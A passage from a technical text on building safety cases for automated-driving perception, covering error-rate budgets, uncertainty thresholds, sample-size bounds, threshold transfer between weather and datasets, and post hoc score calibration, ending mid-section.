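Werling and colleagues warn that the simple product can be inaccurate when several of its probabilities depend on the same variable. They recommend using cautious estimates or splitting the situation into narrower ones. Splitting also helps when the consequences differ between situations. In the simulations of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the same probability of perception failure reduced safety more on open road than at intersections when the car drove fast, but more at intersections when it drove slowly.

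### The Integration Safety Case for Perception

Salay and colleagues make this kind of splitting part of the safety argument. Their template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), links a claim about crashes to error rates that developers can measure on a detector. It has four levels:

1. The top claim limits the probability of a crash caused by misperception.
2. The manufacturer divides this limit among hazards, such as turning left across an oncoming car, and keeps a remainder for hazards that nobody has listed.
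3. For each hazard, the limit is the product of three numbers: how often the situation arises, how often the detector then makes a harmful sequence of errors, and how often that sequence ends in a crash.
4. The error rate is a sum over perception conditions, such as glare or crowding, which affect what the detector sees but not how the car moves.

With *R* for the remainder, the whole argument fits in two lines:

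$$P(\text{crash from misperception}) \le R + \sum_i c_i\, m_i\, h_i, \qquad m_i \le \sum_j m_{ij}\, q_{ij}$$

For hazard *i*, *h* is the exposure to the situation, *m* is the rate of harmful error sequences, and *c* is the crash rate. For condition *j*, *q* is the share of the situations with that condition, and *m_ij* is the error rate in it.

Each hazard also needs an unquantified claim that the listed error sequences include every one that could cause the crash. If developers include missed cars but forget misjudged speeds, the product will be too low however carefully they measure its factors.

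Salay and colleagues call the result formal traceability, because arithmetic connects every low-level limit to the top claim. A manufacturer can work down from a target, dividing it among detectors and conditions, or up from test results to compute a crash limit. For the remainder, they suggest starting from an NHTSA list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. This would leave 0.6% of crashes unlisted if automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers.

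The template covers errors and has no separate place for an uncertainty estimate. A manufacturer can account for the estimate by counting only unflagged errors in *m_ij*, as the worked example does, but then also needs a value for the flagging rate in each condition.

### The stopped car

Salay and colleagues applied the template to PointPillars, a LiDAR detector, using KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. The hazard was a stopped car ahead, and the only error they considered was failing to detect it. Their simulated vehicle drove at up to 40 km/h and received ten frames a second. Its tracker dropped an object after nine consecutive misses, and a crash became unavoidable only after five more frames without braking. A crash therefore required at least 14 missed frames in an approach of at most 55.

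They tested ordinary scenes and crowded ones, defined as having more than ten objects within 40 m:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share of frames in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit after allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on approaches with 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
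| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the error rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the total because the sample is small, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. With only 67 frames, the true miss rate could be as high as 11%, and the chance of 14 misses rises steeply with the miss rate, from about one in ten million at the observed 4.5% to one in 500 at 11%. The easiest way to improve this safety case would be to record more crowded scenes, which requires no change to the detector.

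Salay and colleagues multiply by the exposure and get a limit of 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per tenth of a second. That is about 0.008 per hour, or one crash in 126 hours, although the original number looks close to the target in the worked example. The figure is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes a stopped car at every intersection, a crash after any 14 misses, and no help from other sensors. It still shows how far a single detector can be from a vehicle-level target, and why limits need to be stated with their units.

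The calculation also treats misses as independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues concede that this is wrong for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were missed in every frame, the error rate would be at least 10⁻³, ten times the total they calculated.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reuses the stopped-car hazard with a camera detector and adds monitors that flag unreliable conditions from information such as weather, time of day and image contrast. A neural network monitor flagged about 85% of the hazardous misses but raised needless alarms in 77% of images. The paper's proposed monitor raised needless alarms in only 3% of images but flagged none of the hazardous misses. The percentages are rough because the test images contained only about a dozen such misses, and the monitors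 did not use the detector's own uncertainty. Even so, flagging 90% of errors without constant false alarms is a demanding requirement.

### Uncertainty in the safety argument

The result for crowded scenes reflects doubt about the evidence more than about any particular car. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) calls this assurance uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. It appears as an unknown gap between the manufacturer's estimated failure rate and the actual rate on the road.

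Perception uncertainty and assurance uncertainty weaken a safety claim in different ways. If a detector reports that a pedestrian may be 2 m closer than the box suggests, the claim "the box is within 50 cm" is doubtful for that pedestrian, and the car can slow down. If the claim "the estimate flags 90% of errors" is wrong, the car receives no warning, and every car with the same software drives on as though its margins were sufficient.

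A small chance that a safety argument is wrong can add more to the expected rate of harmful events than the rate calculated in the argument. Suppose a manufacturer is 95% sure of its figure of 10⁻⁷ harmful events an hour, but there is a 5% chance that a false assumption makes the true rate 100 times higher. The expected rate is then about 6 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the assumption is false.

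Burton and Herd grade such doubts with a scale from the economist Sheila Dow. Its first two levels cover randomness and statistical confidence, which a confidence interval can express. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the fourth whether people understand the problem well enough to know what evidence they need. A test with thousands of errors could establish a flagging rate of 90% precisely and still be irrelevant to a city where people carry large umbrellas.

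They look for doubt in an argument's context, its evidence and its reasoning, and apply this to a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs to a pedestrian detector:

- In the context, developers cannot say which inputs are unfamiliar unless they have first defined the familiar ones, and nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian.
- In the evidence, unfamiliar inputs are rare, so developers have to test with synthetic images that may not resemble the real cases.
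- In the reasoning, unfamiliar inputs may not be what causes the dangerous errors, and a monitor that detects them perfectly would then do little for safety.

These doubts apply equally to estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Burton and Herd suggest simplifying the task, for example by requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, and starting with a restricted ODD that is extended as evidence accumulates. They consider a convincing safety argument impossible with current methods if the environment, the task and the system are all poorly understood. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still expect a combination of extensions to conventional assurance to only partly close the gaps.

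### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

A published example from BSI, the British standards body, shows where such gaps can arise in practice. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows a camera-based stop-sign detector through the specification. The starting point is a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Taking into account frame rate, speed and braking distance, Hawkins derives three requirements:

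- The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m.
- It must rarely report a sign that is not there. The wording is ambiguous but probably allows false detections in up to 1% of frames.
- It must place signs within 1.2 m of their true position.

Hawkins then replaces all three with a single requirement for a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. Mean average precision is a standard benchmark score that combines misses, false detections and how well predicted boxes overlap the labeled ones.

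The early steps are easy to follow, but the example doesn't give the permitted number of misses or show how 95% was calculated from it. The frame requirement also shares a weakness that Salay and colleagues acknowledge for unusual cars. If a detector finds 19 of 20 stop signs in every frame but never finds the twentieth, which is behind a branch, it meets the 95% requirement and the vehicle drives through one stop sign in 20. The final step loses more information, because a good score for placing boxes can compensate for missed signs. However, Hawkins says developers must justify the 0.90 threshold against all three requirements.

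None of the requirements concerns an uncertainty estimate. The closest equivalent is a preprocessing step that may reject images that are too dark or noisy, and a rejection could put the vehicle into a safe state. The example does not specify how many unusable images this step has to catch. In the haze test, the chosen network kept its score above 0.90 up to the middle of the haze scale. A requirement on uncertainty could start by specifying how reliably and how soon the system must recognise thicker haze.

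### Enlarged boxes and a missing premise

In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems use a computer to check the reasoning of a safety argument. They start with a detector whose boxes do not always cover the whole pedestrian. They leave the network unchanged and add a post-processor that enlarges every box. To set the size, they compare the detector's boxes with the labels in the training data and take the largest enlargement needed. In their example, every box becomes 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high.

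Their first argument had two premises: the training data represent the ODD faithfully, and the enlarged boxes cover every label in the training data. The conclusion was that the enlarged boxes will cover every pedestrian in the ODD. It sounds convincing, but when Cheng and colleagues translated it into formal logic, the conclusion did not follow. Two premises were missing:

- Every label in the training data must itself cover the whole pedestrian.
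- If box A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

The first is a claim about the world that could easily be false. If labellers tended to cut off outstretched arms, the enlarged boxes could cover every label and still leave an arm in the space that the planner treats as free. The second is a trivial mathematical fact that the theorem prover needed.

The missing premise can also make numerical confidence too high. Some safety engineers assign a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and combine these with standard formulas. If they had complete confidence in both original premises, such a formula would give complete confidence in the conclusion, even though the conclusion did not follow. Cheng and colleagues therefore regard the combined figure as an upper bound on confidence in the conclusion.

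The proof succeeded once they had added the premises, but it does not establish that the premises are true. The premise about training data is extremely strong, since they interpret it to mean that the detector behaves in the whole ODD exactly as it does on the training data, which no real detector does. The post-processor also cannot help a pedestrian for whom the detector produced no box. It enlarges every box equally, so it gives the planner no information about which boxes are doubtful.

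### Do the numbers give false precision?

The worked example requires a flagging rate of 90%, but a manufacturer might know the figures behind it only roughly. If the encounter rate, the safeguard failure rate, the probability of harm and the detector's error rate could each be three times higher or lower, the required flagging rate could be anything from zero to 99.9%. Reporting 90% in a safety case without this range would be misleading.

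A judgment made without numbers still relies on guesses. An engineer who judges that a monitor is "good enough" is assuming something about how often pedestrians appear and how well the other safeguards work, but nobody can check those assumptions. Werling and colleagues find that even approximate quantitative analyses often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative ones.

The calculation also shows which guesses are worth replacing with measurements. A manufacturer can count critical encounters in recordings from ordinary cars and estimate the probability of harm from accident data. Knowing both exactly would lower the worst-case requirement from 99.9% to about 99%, allowing nearly ten times as many unflagged errors. The remaining range would come from the detector's error rate and the safeguards, so testing should concentrate on those.

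The objection is therefore a good reason to use cautious upper limits, show how the result changes with each input, and treat differences smaller than a factor of two or three as meaningless. It also means that the calculation cannot be the whole safety argument, because it includes only the hazards that someone has listed.

### Five demands on an uncertainty estimate

If a safety case relies on an uncertainty estimate, the estimate has to meet five demands:

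- **Meaning.** The manufacturer must define what the estimate refers to and what counts as an error. In the worked example, a flag means that a pedestrian's box may be more than 50 cm out of place.
- **Accuracy in each condition.** The estimate must be good enough wherever errors are frequent or other safeguards are weak. In the spray example, it has to flag about 98% of the errors in spray, and a perfect result in dry weather cannot compensate for a lower figure.
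- **Timeliness.** The flag must come while the response can still work. A car driving at 15 m/s that reacts in half a second and brakes gently at 3 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, so it needs the flag three seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. If gentle braking is the planned response, a later flag counts as a missed error.
- **A defined response.** The planner must have a specified reaction to each level of uncertainty, and tests must show how often that reaction prevents harm. A flag that the planner ignores adds nothing to safety.
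- **Monitoring in service.** The manufacturer must keep checking the figures in the calculation after the cars are on the road. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, derive the safety performance indicators that UL 4600 requires from the doubts about each claim. In the worked example, the encounter rate would be one such indicator. If the fleet moved to a busier city and met 0.5 critical encounters an hour instead of 0.1, the estimate would have to flag 98% of errors instead of 90%, even though the detector had not changed.

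## How much evidence the requirement takes, and when it carries over to new conditions

A manufacturer that relies on an uncertainty estimate has to show that the estimate meets its requirement. In the worked example, the estimate had to flag at least 90% of badly misplaced boxes. To show this with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs a test with at least 29 such errors, and the estimate must flag every one. The detector makes such an error in 1% of critical encounters, so the test takes about 2,900 encounters, or 29,000 hours of driving at 0.1 encounters an hour. The result holds only for driving like that in the test, so a flagging rate measured on dry roads is not evidence of how well the estimate flags errors in spray.

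Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examine both problems for LiDAR detection of cars. They choose an uncertainty threshold using recordings from one condition, such as clear weather, and test whether it still keeps wrong detections within a limit in another, such as rain.

### False acceptances and retention

In their set-up, the software rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold, and the planner never receives it. A detection is wrong if its box does not match a labelled car with an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.5. The performance target limits the false acceptance proportion, which is the share of wrong detections among the accepted detections in a frame, averaged over frames:

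$$a_f(\tau) = \frac{\text{accepted wrong detections in frame } f}{\text{all accepted detections in frame } f}, \qquad A(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\,[a_f(\tau)] \le \alpha$$

Here *τ* is the threshold and *α* is the limit. The false acceptance proportion is an average over frames, so an error counts for more in a frame with few accepted detections. Suppose one frame has ten accepted detections, one of them wrong, and another has a single accepted detection, which is wrong. The shares of wrong detections in the two frames are 0.1 and 1, so the false acceptance proportion is 0.55, although only two of the eleven detections are wrong.

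A frame with no accepted detections counts as zero, so a threshold can meet any limit by rejecting nearly everything. Patel and Jung therefore also report retention, the share of correct detections that the threshold accepts. Low retention is dangerous because each rejected correct detection is a real car missing from the planner's list. They recommend a second performance target for missed objects. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, which requires the threshold to accept a minimum share of cases.

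A vehicle could instead flag uncertain detections and pass them to the planner, which can then slow the vehicle down. The statistics would be the same, with "unflagged" in place of "accepted".

### Learn then Test

A developer could try many thresholds on recorded data and keep the loosest one that stays within the limit. Such a threshold often fails on new data because it met the limit on the recorded data partly by chance. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports that thresholds chosen this way exceeded a 5% limit in 49% to 73% of simulated trials.

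Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, replace this search with a series of statistical tests. Their method works with any trained network and does not change it. Patel and Jung apply it as follows:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds, from strictest to loosest, without using the selection data.
2. Start with the strictest candidate. Assume that its true false acceptance proportion is above the limit, and calculate a p-value, which bounds the probability of results this good under that assumption.
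3. If the p-value is at most *δ*, here 0.05, the candidate passes. Go on to the next looser one.
4. Stop at the first candidate that fails, and use the last one that passed.

For *n* frames with an observed average *Â* no higher than *α*, the p-value is

$$p = \min\left\{ e^{-n\,h(\hat A,\,\alpha)},\; e \cdot P\bigl(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n\hat A \rceil\bigr) \right\}, \qquad h(v,w) = v\ln\frac{v}{w} + (1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-w}$$

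where Bin(*n*, *α*) is the number of failures in *n* independent trials that each fail with probability *α*. With a 1% limit, 400 frames and an observed average of 0.2%, *p* is about 0.15, so the candidate fails even though 0.2% is well below the limit. With 1,000 frames and the same average, *p* is about 0.007 and it passes.

Testing the candidates in a fixed order takes less data. The method can select a bad threshold only if it accepts the first bad candidate on the list, and the chance of that is at most *δ* no matter how many candidates follow. A developer who tested 100 candidates in no particular order would have to test each one at *δ*/100 for the same protection, which takes about two and a half times as much error-free data at a 1% limit.

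With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the false acceptance proportion is at most *α*. This guarantee assumes the frames are independent draws from one distribution, and it covers only new data from that distribution.

### The zero-failure bound

Even a detector that makes no errors in the test needs a minimum amount of data. Suppose that the true false acceptance proportion is just above *α*, and that the errors occur in the pattern that is hardest to notice. In a share *α* of the frames, every accepted detection is wrong, and the other frames contain no errors. The probability that *n* independent frames are all free of errors is then (1 − *α*)*ⁿ*. Unless this is *δ* or less, a detector that exceeds the limit could pass too easily, so

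$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

At *δ* = 0.05 this is about 3/*α*. Patel and Jung use one set of data to select the threshold and another to test it. For the test they use *δ*/2, or 0.025, because they check for errors in both directions. The minimum numbers of error-free units are:

| Limit *α* | To select a threshold (*δ* = 0.05) | To test it (*δ* = 0.025) |
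|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 |

A limit ten times stricter takes ten times as much data. Increasing confidence takes much less additional data, since reducing *δ* from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the requirement only from 299 frames to 528. With the p-value above, a single frame in which every accepted detection is wrong also raises the requirement, from 299 frames to about 570.

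### Why frames from one drive are not independent

The nuScenes validation data contain 6,019 labelled frames, but these provide less evidence for a 1% limit than the same number of independent frames would. They come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, with half a second between labelled frames. If a detector mistakes a hedge for a car in one frame, it will probably do so again in the next, when the hedge looks nearly the same. The errors that Salay and colleagues attribute to a badly reflecting car surface persist in the same way. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats the frames within a nuScenes scene as strongly correlated and therefore resamples whole scenes to calculate confidence intervals.

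If each scene counts once, Patel and Jung have 67 scenes for the test. The lowest limit that these can support, even if none contains a false acceptance, is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/67} = 0.054$$

or about 5.4%. Each test set has at most 12 rain scenes, which cannot support a limit below about 26%. KITTI's 21 test drives cannot support one below about 16%.

Counting each scene only once may be too strict, because forty frames contain more information than one. A standard statistical approximation treats *n* frames in groups of *m*, with correlation *ρ* within each group, as equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent frames. The 67 scenes contain about 2,700 frames. If *ρ* were 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 550 independent frames, enough to support a 1% limit. If *ρ* were 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 130 and could support only a 2.8% limit.

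Patel and Jung leave measuring this correlation to future work. Until someone measures it, a safety case should count scenes. Even that count may overstate the evidence, because several nuScenes scenes can come from one continuous drive with the same car and weather. Methods for grouped data, such as those in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023), may eventually extract more evidence from each scene.

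Looking at whole sequences also matters for safety. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that, in simulated car-following, raising the detection rate for the car ahead above about 75% did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more.

Doubt about independence can also undermine a long run of good results. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate the lowest confidence an assessor can justify when successive miles may be correlated. For an automated vehicle, which nobody expects to be perfect, this confidence eventually falls as failure-free miles accumulate. A long failure-free run is likely from a safe car, but also from a less safe one whose miles nearly all have the same outcome. After enough miles, a few isolated failures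 can leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence against such a strong correlation.

### Testing a threshold in another condition

To find out whether a threshold carries over, Patel and Jung leave it unchanged and apply it to test data from the new condition. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance proportion there, from *L* to *U*. There are three possible outcomes:

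- **Applicable:** *U* is at or below the limit, so the data show that the detector meets the target in the new condition.
- **Not applicable:** *L* is above the limit, so the data show that it does not.
- **Not determined:** the limit lies between *L* and *U*, so the data show neither.

If the units are independent, the chance of a wrong "applicable" or "not applicable" result is at most 2.5% per test. A safety case that relies on several results has to divide this 2.5% among them. With ten conditions, the minimum for testing a 1% limit rises from 368 to 597 units per condition.

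Each detector in the study is an ensemble of four PointPillars networks that share a design but start training from different random values. The software keeps a detection only if at least three of the four networks produce a matching box. Patel and Jung measure two kinds of uncertainty. Spatial uncertainty is 1 minus the average overlap between the networks' boxes. Existence uncertainty is 1 minus their average score, with a score of zero for a network that has no box. If three networks give scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85 and the fourth finds nothing, the existence uncertainty is 0.36.

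They moved thresholds in both directions between near and far cars within KITTI and within nuScenes, between clear weather and rain on nuScenes, and between the two datasets. Before calculating any outcome, they set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. They also set exploratory limits of 5% and 10%, only to help show where the test can reach a definite outcome.

### What the recordings could show

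At the 0.1% and 0.01% limits, there were too few frames to select any threshold. The other three limits gave 240 outcomes across both kinds of uncertainty and five random divisions of the same recordings. When Patel and Jung counted frames, 168 of the 240 were either "applicable" or "not applicable". When they counted sequences, only 5 were, all of them "applicable", on nuScenes and at the exploratory limit of 10%.

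The frame counts therefore suggest where thresholds fail, but they do not give a reliable error probability. At the 1% target, only the transfer of a spatial uncertainty threshold from nuScenes to KITTI was "not applicable" in all five divisions. Two transfers between distances failed in some divisions, and no transfer between clear weather and rain failed. At the exploratory 10% limit, transfers from near to far and from clear weather to rain failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one kind of uncertainty. The failures that occurred in at least four divisions persisted when each sequence went entirely into either the selection or the test data, so near-identical frames in both sets do not explain them.

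The "applicable" outcomes at 1% are not reassuring either, because the thresholds retained at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen in the new condition itself had a median retention of at most 33%, so the main cause was the 1% limit with these detectors rather than moving the threshold. Retention also covers only cars that the ensemble had found. On nuScenes the ensemble had matched 40% of the labelled cars, so a retention of 29% across the dataset would leave the planner with about 12% of all labelled cars.

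### Rain and the limits of AUROC

AUROC, the probability that a correct detection ranks above a wrong one, might seem a convenient way to check whether a threshold will carry over. The transfers below all gave "not applicable" outcomes when Patel and Jung counted frames, but AUROC fell in only two of them:

| Transfer | Uncertainty | AUROC | Wrong detections before any rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
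| Near to far, KITTI | spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, AUROC rose slightly, but the false acceptance proportion rose from 0.09 to 0.17 at a threshold chosen for the exploratory 10% limit. The estimate still separated correct from wrong detections as well as before, but 42% of detections were wrong before rejection, compared with 33% in clear weather. This increase alone would raise the share of wrong detections among all accepted ones from 12% to 17%, which matches the test data. The false acceptance proportion rose more steeply than this pooled share because the wrong detections were also distributed differently across frames.

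The uncertainty values shifted between the datasets. Correct detections had a median spatial uncertainty of 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI. A threshold set on nuScenes was therefore too loose for KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes. AUROC cannot show such a shift because it depends only on the order of the values.

Patel and Jung do not claim that rain caused the failures. The rain scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, there are only 24 of them, and the same label covers both a downpour and a wet road. Changing the dataset also changes the sensor, location, mix of objects and trained detector. Some detections counted as wrong may be real cars that nobody labelled. The study covers only one network design and one object class, and the nuScenes networks had about half of their usual training. The percentages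 may not apply to a production detector, but the minimum number of independent recordings does not depend on the detector.

### More recordings or more thresholds

If the outcome is "not determined", the most direct remedy is to record more data. At a 1% limit, each condition needs at least 299 sequences for selection and 368 for testing, or 667 in total. At 20 seconds each, that is less than four hours of data. The harder part is labelling the sequences and making them independent, which could take hundreds of trips in the rain on different days and roads. At a 0.01% limit, the total rises to about 67,000 sequences per condition. Developers can seek out rain instead of waiting for it, because a separate test in rain does not depend on how often it rains.

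More data will not fix a threshold that is "not applicable". A developer could select a separate threshold for each condition, but the car would then have to recognise the condition while driving. It can use the detected box to estimate an object's distance, but for weather it needs a rain signal, and errors in that signal use up part of the risk budget.

The alternative is a common threshold that is strict enough for every condition. Patel and Jung found no case in which a common threshold for near and far cars was "not applicable", but it retained fewer nearby cars than a threshold selected for them. The loss can be much larger. In simulated data from Zhou and Wang, thresholds that met a 10% limit on familiar groups exceeded it in 27% of trials on unfamiliar ones. Using the strictest threshold from any familiar group reduced this to 1%, but also cut the share of accepted cases from 62%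 to 2%.

### Reweighting, simulation and fleet data

Developers can also try to adapt evidence from other conditions. If the new condition differs only in its mix of inputs, they can give more weight to recordings that resemble it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues tested this on aerofoil noise measurements in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). After a shift in the inputs, ranges designed to contain 90% of the true values contained 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with them.

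Weighting reduces the effective amount of data. With *w_i* for the weight of recording *i*, a common estimate of the effective number is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 50 of 1,000 independent recordings are in rain, but the cars will drive in rain half the time, each rain recording has a weight of 10 and each dry one about 0.53. The 1,000 recordings then count as about 190, fewer than the 299 needed to select a threshold at a 1% limit.

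The loss can be greater for strict error limits. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example in which a group makes up 0.05% of the recorded data but 1% of the cases in use. This gives the group a weight of about 21. For a 5% error limit, the data count as about a fifth of their actual number, and by the same formula they would count as a twenty-first for a 1% limit.

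Weighting also assumes that the same input is as likely to lead to an error in the new conditions as it was in the recordings, and it cannot provide evidence about conditions missing from those recordings. If rain makes detections less reliable in a way the weights do not capture, the guarantee no longer holds.

Simulation can reduce the number of real drives needed. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) pair real drives with simulations of the same drives and use the relation between them to correct the results of a larger set of simulations. At intersections, 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulations estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle as precisely as 807 real drives. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995. In a test with a walking robot, the correlation was 0.07 and the unadjusted method saved almost nothing.

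The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues warn that it may miss rare, severe cases. For a very low false acceptance proportion, the simulator would have to reproduce the detector's rare errors in the scenes where they would occur on the road. Realistic images do not ensure this. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) points out that a perception system may rely on different evidence in simulated and real scenes even when the scenes look alike.

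A fleet can provide far more sequences than a test team. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose counting a network's successes and failures separately for each situation. The data could come from shadow mode, in which the network runs in a car without influencing it. They tried the method on labelled images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. The detector found about 65% of the 24,650 labelled people, but only 5 of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

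Those 22 people are too few for a firm conclusion, especially because the method counts each person as an independent trial, even if several appear in one image. Mistakes about the weather also distort the result. When Herd and colleagues moved clear-day results into the foggy group, even small additions noticeably improved that group's apparent performance. Fleet data also need labels, or some other record of what was on the road, before anyone can count the errors.

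### What a safety case may claim when the outcome is "not determined"

When the outcome is "not determined", a safety case may not claim that the detector meets the target in the new condition or that it fails. Patel and Jung advise treating the condition as unverified and recording more independent data. It would be wrong to rely on the argument that no problem has come to light. When they counted sequences, none of the 240 transfer outcomes was "not applicable", but only five were "applicable". With 67 scenes and a 1% target, the outcome would probably also be "not determined" for a detector whose actual false acceptance proportion was 3%.

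The manufacturer can still use the upper end of the confidence interval. If all 67 test scenes were independent and free of false acceptances, it could claim a false acceptance proportion of at most 5.4% in that condition, with 97.5% confidence. It would put 5.4% into the risk calculation instead of 1%, and would need other safeguards to offset the higher figure. If the total risk is still too high, the condition has to stay outside the ODD until there is more evidence.

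The manufacturer should decide how many sequences to record before testing begins. If it adds a few at a time and repeats the test until the outcome is "applicable", the chance of a false pass grows with each attempt. Any extra rounds of testing have to share the error allowance, just as tests of several conditions do. The safety case should state the retention and the number of independent sequences for every condition in which the manufacturer claims to meet the target.

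## Post hoc methods that work on the detector's outputs

A validated detector may still give uncalibrated scores and boxes without uncertainty ranges. The simplest post hoc methods for calibrating the scores and adding the ranges need only the detector's detections and some labelled recordings to compare them with.

### Grades of post hoc

Authors use the term "post hoc" loosely. For a frozen detector, the important questions are whether its original prediction still stands and how much new software needs validation. On that basis there are three grades:

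- Output-only methods use the boxes, classes and scores that the detector already reports. They work even if a supplier delivers the detector as a sealed program.
- Internal methods also use the network's intermediate values, or rerun it with slightly altered weights to see how far the boxes move. The vehicle keeps using the original boxes. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose is of this kind.
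- Add-ons are small trained parts on a frozen network. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, froze a detector's weights and trained only new outputs for the upper and lower limits of each box side. The old boxes stay the same, but the add-on needs its own validation.

Ensembles and dropout sampling, which runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off, do not qualify as post hoc methods of this kind because they normally replace the detector's box with an average over several runs. Zhang and colleagues point out that the resulting uncertainty describes that average, which generally differs from the box the original network predicts.

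Retraining a network to output a variance is not a post hoc method either. Some published methods combine such a network with a post hoc correction. Beemelmanns and colleagues, for example, correct the variances that their detector learned to predict in training. A manufacturer cannot apply this correction to a frozen detector that doesn't output a variance.

A method that works only on the detector's outputs can still change what the vehicle does. If it alters the scores and the software discards detections below a fixed score, the object list changes. To keep the original list, the software has to apply its threshold to the original score and pass on the new score as an extra value.

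### Recalibrating the score

To recalibrate a detector, developers run it on labelled recordings they did not use for training and mark each detection as correct or wrong. They then fit a function that maps a confidence score to the share of detections with that score that were correct. The vehicle applies this function to every new score.

Platt scaling and temperature scaling both work on the logarithm of the odds. For a score *s*,

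$$z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad q_{\text{Platt}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}, \qquad q_{\text{temperature}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

Platt scaling has two numbers to fit, *a* and *b*. Temperature scaling has only the temperature *T*.

Suppose that 100 held-out detections have a score of 0.95 and 81 of them are correct. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 4.36 to 1, or a probability of 0.81. Developers find this temperature by trying different values and keeping the one with the lowest log loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened):

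| Temperature | A score of 0.95 becomes | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

In practice, developers fit one temperature to detections of all scores together. For the image detector that Timans and colleagues used, the best temperature was 1.3, which would lower a score of 0.95 to 0.91.

A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, so it raises scores below 0.5. With a temperature of 2, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.40 and a score of 0.03 becomes 0.15. In the earlier braking example, the car should brake hard only if the chance of a person is above about 9%. If 3% of the detections with a score of 0.03 really are people, the recalibrated score of 0.15 would make the car brake hard when it should only slow down. Platt scaling can avoid this. With *a* = 0.77 and *b* = −0.80, it lowers 0.95 to 0.81 and leaves 0.03 unchanged.

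Isotonic regression, which uses no fixed formula, sorts the held-out detections by score and merges neighbouring groups until the share of correct detections never falls as the score rises. For the ten toy detections introduced earlier, it assigns a probability of 0 to the score of 0.25, two-thirds to scores from 0.35 to 0.87, and 1 to scores of 0.90 and above. This fits the ten detections perfectly, but only three detections support treating everything scored 0.90 or above as real. Isotonic regression therefore needs far more data than fitting a single temperature does.

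### Scaling a stated box variance

If a detector states a standard deviation *σ* for each box, developers can multiply all of them by one factor. When the errors *e* follow a bell curve, the best factor is

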